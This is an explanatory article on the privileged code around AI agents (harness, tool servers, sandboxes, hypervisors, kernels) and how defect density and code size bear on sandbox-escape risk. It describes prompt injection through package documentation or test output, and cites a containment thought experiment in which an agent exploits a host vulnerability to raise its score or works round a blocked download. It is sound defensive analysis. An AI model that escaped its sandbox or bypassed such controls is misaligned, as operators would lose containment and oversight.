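# The attack surface of privileged code around AI agents: sandboxes, scaffolding and hypervisors

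## What counts as privileged code around an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a shell or a web browser, in a loop. The model only produces text. Other programs turn that text into commands, run them and return the output. Most of these programs have permissions the agent lacks, such as permission to read files outside the project, use passwords or connect to any address on the internet. Privileged code is code that has such permissions and that the agent can influence, directly or indirectly.

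Developers usually run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what those commands can read, write and contact. A sandbox is also software, and software has defects. A defect that an attacker can use to break the system's security policy (the rules about who may do what) is a vulnerability, and an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities is a CVE. An escape occurs when code in a sandbox gains access to the host machine or to another sandbox.

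### One request, layer by layer

When a user asks a coding agent to "install this package and run the tests", this harmless request passes through a long series of programs, nearly all of which have some power that the agent lacks. Products arrange these programs differently and many leave some out, but a company that runs agents in the cloud may well have all of them.

The user's text arrives at the harness (also called scaffolding), the program around the model that builds its context, dispatches tool calls and checks permissions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness's work as a short algorithm. The harness waits for an event, retrieves the session's history and any relevant memory, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the output contains a tool call, the harness parses the call, executes the tool, appends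 the result to the list of messages and calls the model again, until a stopping condition is met. The paper covers general-purpose assistants of the OpenClaw type, which run on a user's own machine, and not coding agents, but the loop is the same in both.

In the example, the model responds with a request to run a package manager. The model has no privileges at this point, since it cannot open a file or a connection. Pirch and colleagues treat it as completely untrusted, like an ordinary user on a shared computer. However, a developer who relies on the model's refusals for safety is in effect treating it as a trusted component.

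The harness has a lot of power. It holds the key used to pay for model calls, can approve a command or ask the user to approve it, and writes the log. It often runs under the user's own account, so it can read whatever the user can. Pirch and colleagues found that in many OpenClaw-style agents, tool execution, memory management and file access share a trust domain with the rest of the agent. In those agents, nothing beneath the harness checks what it does.

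From there the call may go to a tool server, such as an MCP server, which offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. A server in front of a code-hosting service holds a token for that service, and a server that offers a shell has the right to start commands in a sandbox. The agent never sees the token and can only send requests to the server, but if the server checks those requests badly, the agent can still use the token through it. Security engineers call a program that can be made to misuse its authority in this way a confused deputy.

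The sandbox runtime selects which directories will be visible inside the sandbox, limits memory and processes, and starts the command with reduced permissions. On Linux it may also install a seccomp filter, a set of rules that limits which system calls (requests from a program to the kernel) a process may make. This work requires authority over the host. A runtime can expose any host directory to a sandbox, and many runtimes run as root, the account with no restrictions. If the runtime leaves credentials in the sandbox environment, they become ambient authority, which any code there can use without requesting permission. Services with many sandboxes add an orchestration layer, which creates, configures, connects and destroys sandboxes and agents, and therefore has power over all of them.

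When the package manager starts, it has to create files, launch processes and open a connection, and each of these takes a system call. In a container, the host kernel, the operating system core of the physical machine, handles the call directly. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured five sandbox products and found that the container-based one reported a kernel version identical to the host's. In a virtual machine, a separate guest kernel handles the call. The guest kernel can read every file and process inside that machine, whatever account the agent uses, and can address the machine's virtual devices. A userspace kernel such as gVisor is a third arrangement, in which an ordinary process handles system calls in place of the host kernel.

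The package's files must be written to a disk, but a virtual machine has only an emulated one. When the guest kernel signals a write, the processor typically suspends the guest and passes control to the hypervisor, the code that uses processor features to keep virtual machines separate. A companion program, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), emulates the disk. It can read and write all of the guest's memory and open the host files that stand in for disks. A microVM is a virtual machine built to start quickly, with very few emulated devices. Beneath the VMM, the host kernel carries out the real reads and writes. It can inspect every process on the machine, including every sandbox, and on Linux it contains the usual hypervisor, KVM.

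The download itself goes through an egress proxy, a service that all of the sandbox's permitted network traffic must pass through. The sandbox can reach only the proxy, which can reach the internet. Some proxies also add a credential to outgoing requests so that the sandbox never has to hold it. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper around OpenClaw, has a roughly similar gateway that filters both network connections and calls to the model.

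Finally the tests run, and the harness receives their output and appends it to the model's context. In this way, text that the package's author wrote reaches the harness, the log and the model without any attack on a kernel.

Published descriptions of the stack tend to cover only half of it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov distinguish four layers (guest programs, guest kernel, runtime or VMM, and host kernel) and exclude attacks on the orchestration layer from their threat model. Pirch and colleagues describe the harness, tools and gateway in detail but treat the host mostly as something to protect.

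### The trusted computing base and the attack surface

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the system's security policy. "Trusted" here means only that security depends on the component, whether or not the component is trustworthy.

The definition mentions a policy, so what belongs to the TCB depends on the policy. If the rule is that an agent's commands must not read other files on the host, the TCB includes the sandbox runtime, the VMM, the hypervisor and the host kernel. It excludes the guest kernel, because a virtual machine should contain an attacker who controls everything inside it. If the rule is that the agent must not publish the company's source code, the TCB also includes the egress proxy and any tool server that can write to a public repository. A tool server that uploads whatever it receives can leak the code even if the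 hypervisor has no flaws.

The attack surface consists of the parts of the privileged code that an attacker can reach with inputs they choose. Every routine in the host kernel is part of the trusted computing base (TCB), but a routine that handles some obscure network protocol is part of the attack surface only if something in the sandbox can cause it to run.

The wish to keep trusted code small goes back to 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles (reproduced for computer security students in Levchenko's *Principles*, 2017). Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs that someone must audit for possible misuse. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Saltzer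 and Schroeder reasoned that normal use will not expose a mistake that opens an unwanted access path, because normal users do not try such paths. Line-by-line inspection might expose it, but only if the program is small enough to inspect.

The term "trusted computing base" is often credited to John Rushby, but Nibaldi (1979) used it two years before him, in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, to mean all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. Her specification required the TCB to mediate every access, protect itself from interference, and be suitable for verification. To aid verification, designers were to leave out any operation not strictly related to security.

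In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) explained why this proved hard. The security kernels of the time imposed one policy on the whole system, and ordinary jobs kept needing exemptions. A print spooler, for instance, had to delete files after printing them, which the policy forbade. The spooler therefore became a "trusted process" that was allowed to break the rule, and every such process enlarged the TCB. Rushby proposed a separation kernel, which enforces only isolation. It gives each component an environment that the component cannot distinguish from its own machine, and lets components communicate only through designated channels. A working example on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer did no scheduling, barred devices from accessing memory directly, and took up about 5,000 words of memory, including data. Today's hypervisors do a similar job but have far more features.

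Keeping a security kernel small took deliberate effort. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, remarked that a security kernel tends to be "rather large, complex, and unstructured". The 1985 edition of the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating secure systems, required developers seeking the higher ratings to minimise the complexity of the trusted computing base (TCB) and exclude modules that were not critical to protection.

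### Size, reach and authority

People often conflate three quantities when they discuss attack surface: how much code is trusted, how much of it an attacker can reach, and what it has the authority to do if it fails. More code tends to contain more defects, and engineers measure the rate as defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code (kLOC). Reach determines how many of those defects an attacker can trigger. How useful each defect is to the attacker depends on the authority of the program that contains it.

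A 200-line helper program might run as root on the host and mount any directory that a request names, while a million-line compiler runs inside the sandbox with no credentials and no rights beyond the agent's own. The compiler surely has more bugs, but an attacker gains nothing by exploiting them because the agent can already do everything the compiler can. A single mistake in how the helper checks directory names, however, could expose the host. If the helper instead took no requests from the sandbox and read only a fixed configuration file at start-up, the attacker would have no way to exploit it, even though its size and authority would be the same.

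Rushby's 1981 paper describes a real design of this kind, a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. The component on the computer's side handles message protocols and is too large and complex to verify. It also needs an unencrypted channel to the network side for packet headers, through which it could leak the user's data. The designers put a small program, the censor, on this channel to check that whatever passes looks like legitimate protocol traffic. Rushby called the censor the only software in the design with a security-critical task.

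Agent developers have also tried small cores. Nanobot, an OpenClaw-type assistant, has a core loop of under 6,000 lines. Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attack scenarios against it with its sandbox switched on. All five that targeted the sandbox boundary failed, but seven of the other 11 succeeded, including reading another user's data and sending messages to outsiders. The small core did not prevent these attacks because nothing in the design withheld the authority they used. Pirch and colleagues warn that moving functions out of a core while they keep their privileges "merely relocates complexity without reducing authority".

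Reach is also hard to measure. In tests by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, the seccomp filter on Firecracker, a VMM for microVMs, permitted 55 system calls, while the filter on gVisor permitted 84. By that count, Firecracker has the smaller surface. But when they probed for 14 kernel features, each tied to a known family of attacks, they could reach 7 in the Firecracker-based sandbox and 5 in gVisor, partly because gVisor refuses some requests regardless of what its filter permits. Whether a reachable feature is exploitable also depends on factors such as the version of the kernel inside the guest.

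### Where hostile input comes from

The request to install a package was harmless, so any attack on the privileged code must start elsewhere. Such attacks have three likely sources, which reach different parts of the stack first.

An outsider with no access to the machine can use prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The package's documentation could carry such text, or an error message from one of its tests. Pirch and colleagues note that current models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, and all four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. The model then produces a well-formed tool call, which goes first to the harness and the tool servers. Those components hold credentials, so the outsider may never need a flaw in a kernel.

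A malicious package can attack without manipulating the model, because many package managers run scripts during installation. Running the tests executes more of the package's code. All of this code has whatever permissions the sandbox grants, and it makes system calls and sends network traffic directly. A permission check in the harness covers only the harmless-looking command that started the code, so the kernel, the runtime or VMM, and the proxy must contain the rest. Add-ons for agents carry the same danger. Pirch and colleagues cite the scanning service VirusTotal, which in February 2026 documented hundreds of malicious "skills", the third-party extensions that OpenClaw-style agents install.

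An attack may also involve no outsider, because an agent can pursue its user's task by means nobody authorised, such as looking for a way round a blocked download. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a highly capable system that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest score. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code, which lets them set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in its field. A system that did the same might notice that the surrounding test software stores scores in a wider field, and that it could get a still higher score by exploiting a vulnerability in the host. It could do this without ill will towards anyone. An agent can also try both tool calls and code inside the sandbox, and use the error messages to adjust its attempts.

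Earlier work on AI confinement had mostly dealt with superintelligent systems and with measures too burdensome for a working laboratory. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues asked what ordinary security engineering could offer. They proposed least privilege and several layers of containment, arranged so that an attacker can probe an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones. Their diagram of a sample system shows two routes that bypass these layers, both through the AI's outputs. These routes reduce the effective depth of the containment, so Babcock and colleagues judged them more critical to defend. The harness of a current agent is often on such a route because it parses the model's output outside the sandbox.

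For their follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched the CVE database for common virtualization and sandboxing products. Every major product they checked had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years, at a rate that suggested to them that many more remained. They advised designers to consider an interface's complexity, and the security history of the project behind it, before exposing it to an AI. The paper does not name the products or give the number of vulnerabilities, so readers cannot tell from it whether larger products had more.

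## How does the number of defects grow with the amount of code?

Defect density is the number of known defects per thousand lines of code (kLOC), so a 50,000-line program with 200 known defects has a defect density of 4. Vulnerability density is the number of vulnerabilities per kLOC. Most defects, such as a misaligned column in a report or a crash that only the program's owner can cause, are of no use to an attacker.

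Tomcat 6.0, a web server written in Java, had roughly one published vulnerability for every five bugs. *Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective* (Alenezi and Abunadi, 2015) lists 114 bugs for a 6.0 release with about 300,000 lines, or 0.38 per kLOC. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (Wagner, 2016) reports 24 published vulnerabilities across the 6.0 releases. The ratio is only approximate because the two counts come from different collections.

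Small decisions about what to count can change the density calculated for the same program by a factor of four. Wagner counted only the 11 vulnerabilities rated important or moderate, and divided them by 151,509 source lines to get 0.07 per kLOC. Counting all 24 vulnerabilities would give 0.16. Dividing the 11 vulnerabilities by all 306,675 lines in the files would give 0.04.

Defect counts also depend on when the defects were reported. *The Distribution of Program Sizes and Its Implications* (Zhang, Tan and Marchesi, 2009) separates defects in the programming tool Eclipse reported in the six months before a release from those reported in the six months after. The pre-release count covers defects that testers caught, so a high number may mean bad code or good testing. The post-release count covers defects that testers missed and users noticed, so it rises with the number of users and the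 length of the reporting period. Comparing one project's pre-release count with another's post-release count therefore reveals almost nothing about which has better code. An attacker cares about the defects that remain in the released program, including those nobody has reported.

Vulnerabilities can stay hidden for a long time. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) found that in three widely used cryptographic libraries, the median time between the release that introduced a vulnerability and the release that fixed it was 4.18 years. A count that covered only the first six months after a release would miss most such flaws.

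### Estimates of defect density

A common estimate of 6 faults per kLOC on average, and 0.5 to 1 at best, comes from *Reexamining the Fault Density–Component Size Connection* (Hatton, 1997). *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites it alongside a range of 1 to 3 from *An Empirical Study of Software Reuse vs. Defect-Density and Stability* (Mohagheghi and colleagues, 2004), which covers one large telecom system at Ericsson. *Algorithm-driven Development* (Jawish, Evrard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shah and colleagues (2012) found a higher average of 7.47 defects per kLOC over 109 projects. The average for the Java projects was 5.9.

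Defect density varies widely around these averages. Alenezi and Abunadi compared eight open-source Java systems from one public dataset. The text editor jEdit had 12 recorded bugs in about 202,000 lines, or 0.06 per kLOC. Xerces, which reads XML files, had 1,596 in about 141,000 lines, or 11.3 per kLOC. The two densities differ by a factor of almost 190, even though both programs are written in the same language. Some of that difference surely reflects how carefully each project recorded its bugs.

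Biggs and colleagues applied the lowest estimate, 0.5 bugs per kLOC, to the 26 million lines of the Linux kernel and got about 13,000 bugs. They consider this optimistic, since kernel code is unusually complex. The result is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the rate comes from other kinds of software. It also includes bugs of every kind, most of which are not vulnerabilities.

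### Proportional growth, or a best size?

Estimating the number of defects by multiplying defect density by code size assumes that defects grow in proportion to code. Researchers have debated this assumption for decades, mostly by comparing components of a single system, such as files, classes or packages.

In a 1997 article, Hatton reported that medium-sized components were proportionately more reliable than small or large ones, and he put the best size at 200 to 400 lines in any language. Other researchers also found a best size, but their values ranged from 83 statements for Ada components to 877 lines for Jovial components. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) reviews this literature and calls the idea the "Goldilocks Conjecture", a name given by Fenton and Neil. If this conjecture were true, breaking a program into small pieces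 would make it less reliable, which would be a problem for security engineers, who want privileged components to be small.

Supporters offered several explanations for why large components seemed to have fewer defects per line. Testing one part of a large component also exercises the parts connected to it, so some code is tested without tests of its own. Mistakes in the interfaces between components may be spread evenly across components, which would give small ones more defects per line. Large components may also only appear to have fewer defects per line, because testers cover less of them and leave more faults undiscovered.

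El-Emam and colleagues argued that much of the pattern is an artefact of arithmetic. Density is faults divided by size, so a graph of density against size has size on both axes. Suppose every component has one fault from its connections to other components, plus 5 faults per kLOC of its own code. A 100-line component then has 1.5 faults, a density of 15 per kLOC, while a 1,000-line component has 6 faults, a density of 6 per kLOC. Density falls even though each added line brings faults at the same rate.

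The petrologist Felix Chayes derived an approximate formula for the worst case, in which faults and size have no relation at all. If V is a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean, the correlation between density and size is about

r ≈ −V(size) / √(V(size)² + V(faults)²).

When the two quantities vary equally, r is about −0.71, so a researcher who sees only the density graph would mistakenly report a strong relationship. If faults are exactly proportional to size, density is flat, and a careless reader may wrongly conclude that size does not affect the number of faults.

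Alenezi and Abunadi studied eight Java systems and concluded that larger products have lower defect density. In their table, the rank correlation between size and density is −0.57, on a scale from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. But the rank correlation between size and the number of bugs is almost exactly zero. Density tended to fall with size because it is the number of bugs divided by size, and the number of bugs was unrelated to size.

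Rosenberg used simulations to show that defect density and module size correlate negatively even when faults and size are independent. Malaiya (2020) raises a fair objection in *Module Size & Defect Density*: independence is itself a strong claim, because if a module's faults do not depend on its size, larger modules really do have lower defect density. The falling curve is then correct as a description. Supporters of a best size used it to advise merging small components, but it cannot establish that merging them would remove faults.

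One can avoid the problem by relating the number of faults directly to size. El-Emam and colleagues did this for two C++ systems and a commercial Java application, using four measures of size, to look for a threshold beyond which faults rise sharply. They found none and concluded that faults increase continuously with class size. Fenton and Ohlsson had earlier found no obvious relationship between size and fault density in a system at Ericsson, although they pooled faults from before and after release. Fenton's table of hypotheses in *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* records only "weak support" for size as a predictor of a module's pre-release faults.

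It remains unclear whether defects grow exactly in proportion to code, and two analyses of the same Eclipse data support different answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the largest 20% of files in version 3.0 held 62% of pre-release defects and 61% of post-release defects, which they took as a reason to inspect large files first. However, the curve they fitted to the file sizes implies that those files also held about 70% of the code. Their defect density was therefore roughly a third lower than that of the other files, which suggests that defects grow somewhat more slowly than code.

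*Power-laws and the Conservation of Information in discrete token systems* (Hatton, 2017) reached the opposite conclusion. Hatton argued that defects in a mature component should follow t × log a, where t is its length in tokens (the words and symbols of a programming language) and a is the number of different tokens it uses. Longer components usually use more different tokens, so defects would grow slightly faster than length. The formula fitted both Eclipse and the NAG library, a collection of mathematical routines in Fortran, with adjusted R² values of 0.92 and 0.89 (1 is a perfect fit). But each point on his graphs was the average for all components with the same number of defects. Averaging hides how widely individual components differ, so the close fit does not show that the formula can predict the defects in a particular file.

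These departures from proportion are small compared with the 190-fold spread between whole programs. Even if components have a best size, it does not follow that programs do. When estimating the risk in privileged code, it is reasonable to assume that defects grow in proportion to the amount of code, as long as the defect density used comes from similar code.

### What the security data add

Comparing vulnerability counts between programs is risky because projects report vulnerabilities differently, and more CVEs are found in programs that are heavily searched. Blessing and colleagues therefore compared releases of a single program, the encryption library OpenSSL. For each release, they calculated the net lines added since the preceding one and counted the CVEs it introduced.

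| OpenSSL release | Year | Net lines added | CVEs introduced | CVEs per kLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.8 | 2005 | 23,174 | 28 | 1.2 |
| 1.0.0 | 2010 | 15,510 | 12 | 0.77 |
| 1.0.1 | 2012 | 18,766 | 33 | 1.76 |
| 1.0.2 | 2015 | 22,236 | 25 | 1.12 |

The average is a little over one CVE per thousand lines added. The rank correlation of 0.8 between lines and CVEs that Blessing and colleagues also report isn't strong evidence of a link, although they call the correlation strong. Four releases can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 4 of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce one that high a sixth of the time. The printed figures actually give a correlation of 0.4, which chance would match or exceed in 9 of the 24 orders.

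The rate itself is more informative, though it has errors in both directions. It is too low because it leaves out undiscovered vulnerabilities. It is too high because it uses net lines, which understate how much code the developers wrote: replacing 10,000 old lines with 10,000 new ones counts as no change. OpenSSL 1.0.1 also contained Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's private memory, and the attention it drew in 2014 may have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in that release.

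Heartbleed also led to a natural experiment, in which the OpenBSD project and Google each copied OpenSSL and removed much of its code, producing LibreSSL and BoringSSL respectively. Blessing and colleagues took 59 vulnerabilities that were already in OpenSSL at the time but were discovered only after both copies were out, and checked each copy's source code for them. LibreSSL had removed 22% of the code and 25% of the vulnerabilities (15 of 59), while BoringSSL had removed 70% of the code but only 41% of the vulnerabilities (24 of 59).

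This is better evidence than the correlation, because the code was the same and the vulnerabilities were still unknown when the developers made their cuts. Removing code did remove vulnerabilities, but the BoringSSL figures do not support the linear correspondence that Blessing and colleagues describe. The 30% of the code that Google kept held 59% of the vulnerabilities, a density more than three times that of the code it discarded. Google had dropped outdated ciphers and protocols and kept the parts that its browser and phones needed. Perhaps people search widely used code more, or perhaps the core of the library was harder to write. In either case, someone who deletes the least used 70% of a program should not expect 70% fewer vulnerabilities.

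The same study allows an estimate of how many vulnerabilities were in OpenSSL at one time. On the day its developers announced Heartbleed, OpenSSL had 269,179 lines and 59 vulnerabilities that became known later, or about 0.22 per kLOC. The rate of about 1.2 per kLOC added counts every vulnerability that developers introduced, including those they later repaired, but an attacker can use only those still in the code.

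Comparing vulnerabilities per line added with vulnerabilities per line in the whole system can produce absurd results. Blessing and colleagues give 0.40 CVEs per kLOC added for Ubuntu Linux between 2010 and 2015. Wagner cites an average of 0.0054 known vulnerabilities per kLOC for several releases of Windows and Red Hat Linux, from work by Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray. The first figure is about 75 times the second, even though Ubuntu and Red Hat are both versions of Linux. The first divides by the lines added and the second by all the lines in the system, and the two also come from different years and counting methods.

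Tomcat's vulnerability density of 0.07 per kLOC is about 13 times the average for Windows and Red Hat. Wagner remarked that smaller systems seemed to have a higher density, and suggested this was because almost all of Tomcat is open to access from outside. An operating system contains millions of lines that no remote attacker can reach, which add to its size but add few vulnerabilities to the count. If this is right, the apparent effect of size is partly due to how much of the code attackers can reach. Wagner also thought that vulnerability density might be an unsuitable measure, since it appears to depend so much on the size and type of system.

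### Age, change, language and type of code

Old code tends to have fewer defects left because people have had time to find them. In a 2004 study at Ericsson, Mohagheghi and colleagues found a lower defect density in components that several products reused than in components written for one product. The reused components also had fewer defects after delivery, but a larger share of their defects were in the highest severity class, which is less reassuring for security. *The Advantages of Reused Software Components*, by Bazilchuk and Mohagheghi, describes the records used in this kind of analysis, more than 13,000 problem reports from Ericsson's site in Grimstad, Norway.

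OpenSSL provides a little more evidence about how code ages. People found all 59 of the old vulnerabilities between 2014 and 2016, and none from then until the study's data ended in 2020. The intense search after Heartbleed may have found most of what the methods of those years could find, but better methods might find more. A low count is even weaker evidence of few defects when few people have examined the code. As Hatton observed in 2017, one way to achieve a low defect count is very poor testing.

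Changing code can undo the benefit of age, because a rewritten line has had none of the scrutiny of the line it replaced, even if the rest of the program is 20 years old. This applies to repairs too. Blessing and colleagues found that the patch for one OpenSSL vulnerability introduced a new one. The effect matters for a privileged component that gets new features every week, because much of its code may be new even if its total size barely changes.

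The programming language affects both the number and the kind of defects. Alenezi and Abunadi cite a comparison by Phipps in which C++ programs had two to three times as many defects per line as Java programs. Language also affects security because C and C++ leave memory management to the programmer. In the eight cryptographic libraries that Blessing and colleagues studied, all written in C or C++, 37% of the vulnerabilities were memory errors and only 27% involved cryptography. A memory-safe language such as Java or Rust prevents most memory errors, but not missing permission checks, and Tomcat, which is written in Java, still has a relatively high density of vulnerabilities.

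Some kinds of code are harder to get right than others. OpenSSL gained 1.19 CVEs per thousand lines added between about 2010 and 2015, compared with 0.45 for Mozilla's cryptographic library NSS and 0.29 for the network analyser Wireshark. One possible reason is that OpenSSL's code branches more. Cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, averaged 6.5 in OpenSSL's files and 2.9 in Wireshark's. But complexity cannot be the whole explanation, because NSS was more complex than Ubuntu Linux (4.7 against 4.3) and had nearly the same rate of CVEs.

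Such measures are hard to interpret because longer code usually scores higher on all of them. Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell (2021) raise this problem in *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI*. They ran an automatic checker over 197,726 packages from the public Python index and obtained more than 749,000 warnings, with at least one in about 46% of the packages. But the number of lines was a poor predictor of the number of warnings, which they link to the small size of most packages.

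These warnings were unverified, so the result is only weak evidence about exploitable flaws. It does suggest that size is a less useful guide for very small programs, where what the code does matters more. The checker issues many of its warnings when a program performs a risky operation, such as starting another program. A tool server that starts commands for an agent performs such an operation even if it has only 50 lines.

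### An estimate of reachable vulnerabilities

Size, density and reach combine in a simple formula:

expected reachable vulnerabilities = sum over components of (kLOC × vulnerabilities per kLOC × share reachable)

The sum includes every component that the security policy depends on. The density should count only vulnerabilities still present in the running version. OpenSSL's 0.22 in April 2014 is closer to this measure than its rate per line added. The last term is the share of those vulnerabilities in code the attacker can reach. Using the share of lines instead assumes that vulnerabilities are spread evenly, which the BoringSSL case gives reason to doubt.

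The table below compares a monolithic kernel, a VMM and a microkernel. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary processes. Biggs and colleagues give 26 million lines of code for Linux and 9,000 for the microkernel seL4. The 85,000 lines for the VMM are an assumption. The two defect densities are illustrative, not measurements of these systems, and the table assumes for now that an attacker can reach all the code.

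| Component | Size in kLOC | Vulnerabilities at 0.01 per kLOC | Vulnerabilities at 0.1 per kLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic kernel | 26,000 | 260 | 2,600 |
| VMM | 85 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Microkernel | 9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The kernel is about 300 times larger than the VMM, so even if its code were ten times better, the kernel would have 260 expected vulnerabilities and the VMM 8.5. The VMM is only about nine times larger than the microkernel, so a tenfold difference in code quality can outweigh the difference in size. A well-made VMM, with 0.85 expected vulnerabilities, is slightly ahead of a badly made microkernel, with 0.9. In general, a smaller component keeps its advantage only while the size ratio exceeds the factor by which its density and reachable share together are worse.

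The kernel can have more vulnerabilities than the VMM in total but fewer that an attacker can reach. If an attacker could reach only 3% of the better-made kernel but all of the worse-made VMM, the kernel would contribute 7.8 reachable vulnerabilities and the VMM 8.5. The real shares depend on the sandbox. A kernel's source code also includes drivers for hardware that a given machine does not have, which add to the kernel's line count but not to its attack surface.

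A real sandbox seldom replaces one component with another. A VMM usually runs on top of a host kernel, so both belong in the sum. If all the code has the lower density of 0.01 and a program in a container can reach 5% of the host kernel, the expected number of reachable defects is 13. If the program instead runs in a virtual machine from which it can reach half of the VMM and 1% of the host kernel, the VMM contributes about 0.4 and the kernel 2.6, for a total of 3. The virtual machine is better, but most of the remaining risk comes from the kernel underneath. Deleting half of the VMM's code would remove only 0.2 expected defects, while halving the reachable part of the kernel would remove 1.3. A system built on the microkernel also needs drivers and a file system, which belong in the sum if the policy depends on them.

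An attacker needs only one usable vulnerability, so the chance that at least one is within reach matters as well as the expected number, E. If vulnerabilities occur independently, that chance is 1 − e^(−E). It is almost 100% for the container in the example (E = 13) and 95% for the virtual machine (E = 3). For the microkernel alone, it is 59% at the higher density and 9% at the lower. Reducing the expected number from 13 to 3 makes the attacker's search longer but nearly always leaves something to find. Removing code gives a good chance that no usable flaw exists only if it brings the expected number below about one.

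## Does a smaller trusted computing base prevent serious vulnerabilities?

An operating system needs drivers, file systems and network code whatever its design. Moving this code out of the kernel takes away most of its privileges, so a flaw in it may do much less damage.

### Monolithic kernels and microkernels

A monolithic kernel, such as the Linux or Windows kernel, runs nearly all of these services in the processor's privileged mode, where they share the same memory. Nothing inside the kernel stops a faulty network driver from overwriting the code that checks file permissions. An attacker who takes over the driver therefore controls the whole machine, and every program's security depends on every loaded driver, including those the program never uses.

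A microkernel keeps only a few functions in privileged mode, mainly controlling memory and passing messages between processes. Each driver has its own memory, and so does the file system. To open a file, a program sends a message to the file system's process, and the microkernel delivers it. The network driver needs access to the network card and little else. An attacker who takes over the driver can drop or alter packets but cannot read the file system's memory, provided the hardware also restricts which memory the card can reach.

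The extra messages take time. Biggs and colleagues count two switches between ordinary and privileged mode for a request to a monolithic kernel, and four for a request to a microkernel-based system, plus two switches between processes. Microkernels of the 1980s were slow, but the L4 microkernel showed in 1993 that the messages could be fast, and on modern hardware a round trip takes a fraction of a microsecond. Kernels in the L4 family have also stayed small, growing from 6,000 lines of code to 9,000 in 20 years. Linux had 26 million lines in 2018, according to Biggs and colleagues. *Why Change the Kernel When You Have seL4?* (Heiser, 2025) gives a figure of 40 million.

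### What a redesign would do to 115 Linux flaws

Biggs and colleagues examined all 115 Linux CVEs rated critical as of late 2017. They imagined an operating system that had all of Linux's functions but ran on the microkernel seL4, and a bug-free application on it that needs the network, disk storage and a display. For each CVE, they judged whether the same flaw in this system would let an attacker read or alter the application's data, or stop the application from working. Two of the three authors rated each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. If a CVE entry listed code execution as a possibility, they assumed that an attacker could achieve it.

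One of the flaws, CVE-2015-4001, was in a driver for USB devices connected over Wi-Fi. The driver could miscalculate a length and copy too much network data into memory. Linux runs this driver in the kernel, so an attacker could crash the machine or possibly run code with the kernel's privileges. In a microkernel system, the driver would be a process that could communicate with the Wi-Fi service and the programs using the device but do little else. The imagined application does not use the device, so the raters counted the flaw as eliminated.

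Three CVE entries had too little information to rate. The other 112 fell into five groups:

| Effect of the redesign | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by separating services | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated if the microkernel is also formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of a service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but the attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

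An unverified microkernel would therefore eliminate 29% of the flaws and a verified one 40%. Others could only interrupt a service, so in total 57% would be eliminated or reduced to low severity. Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% would no longer be critical.

The 96% figure depends on verification, although the paper's introduction attributes it to microkernel-based design in general. The 12 flaws in the second group were in functions that any kernel must perform, such as managing the tables that control which memory a process can use. An unverified microkernel could contain the same mistakes. If it did, 17 flaws would remain critical, and the share that lost this rating would fall to 85%.

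Heiser, one of the three authors, explains in *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), a post on his blog microkerneldude, that most of the 43 weakly mitigated flaws gave control of the graphics processor. An attacker with that control could change what appears on the screen to trick a person into typing a password. A server that runs agents usually has no such screen, so the remaining danger there may be smaller than the figure of 43 suggests. The five unaffected flaws let attackers compromise a machine before its operating system starts. One was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which could replace the phone's firmware through an internal connection.

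### How far to trust the percentages

Because the comparison system does not exist, raters can trace a known Linux flaw into an imagined design but cannot count the new flaws that a real system would contain. When a reader of the blog asked about new attack routes, Heiser replied that he did not see how a better architecture would create new classes of attack, but he accepted that keeping a system strictly modular might be harder than builders expect. The paper rates this risk as low to medium because Minix and QNX already separate their services, and QNX is in routine use in safety-critical products. That is good evidence that separation is feasible, but neither system has everything that Linux has.

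The raters also had a stake in the result. Heiser had worked on microkernels for about 25 years, his work led to seL4, and his co-authors were two undergraduates. Having each person rate the flaws independently helps catch careless mistakes, but it doesn't correct for an expectation they all share. At least two of the ratings look inconsistent. The paper's text explains why one file-system flaw threatens only availability, but its results table lists it as also threatening confidentiality and integrity. Another reader asked why the raters had counted one USB flaw as eliminated but decided that a second would still expose data. Heiser answered on microkerneldude that after more than five years the details were difficult to reconstruct. A single misrating changes a percentage by less than one point, but a consistent bias could change it much more. The paper's margin of error of about nine points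 accounts only for the small number of cases.

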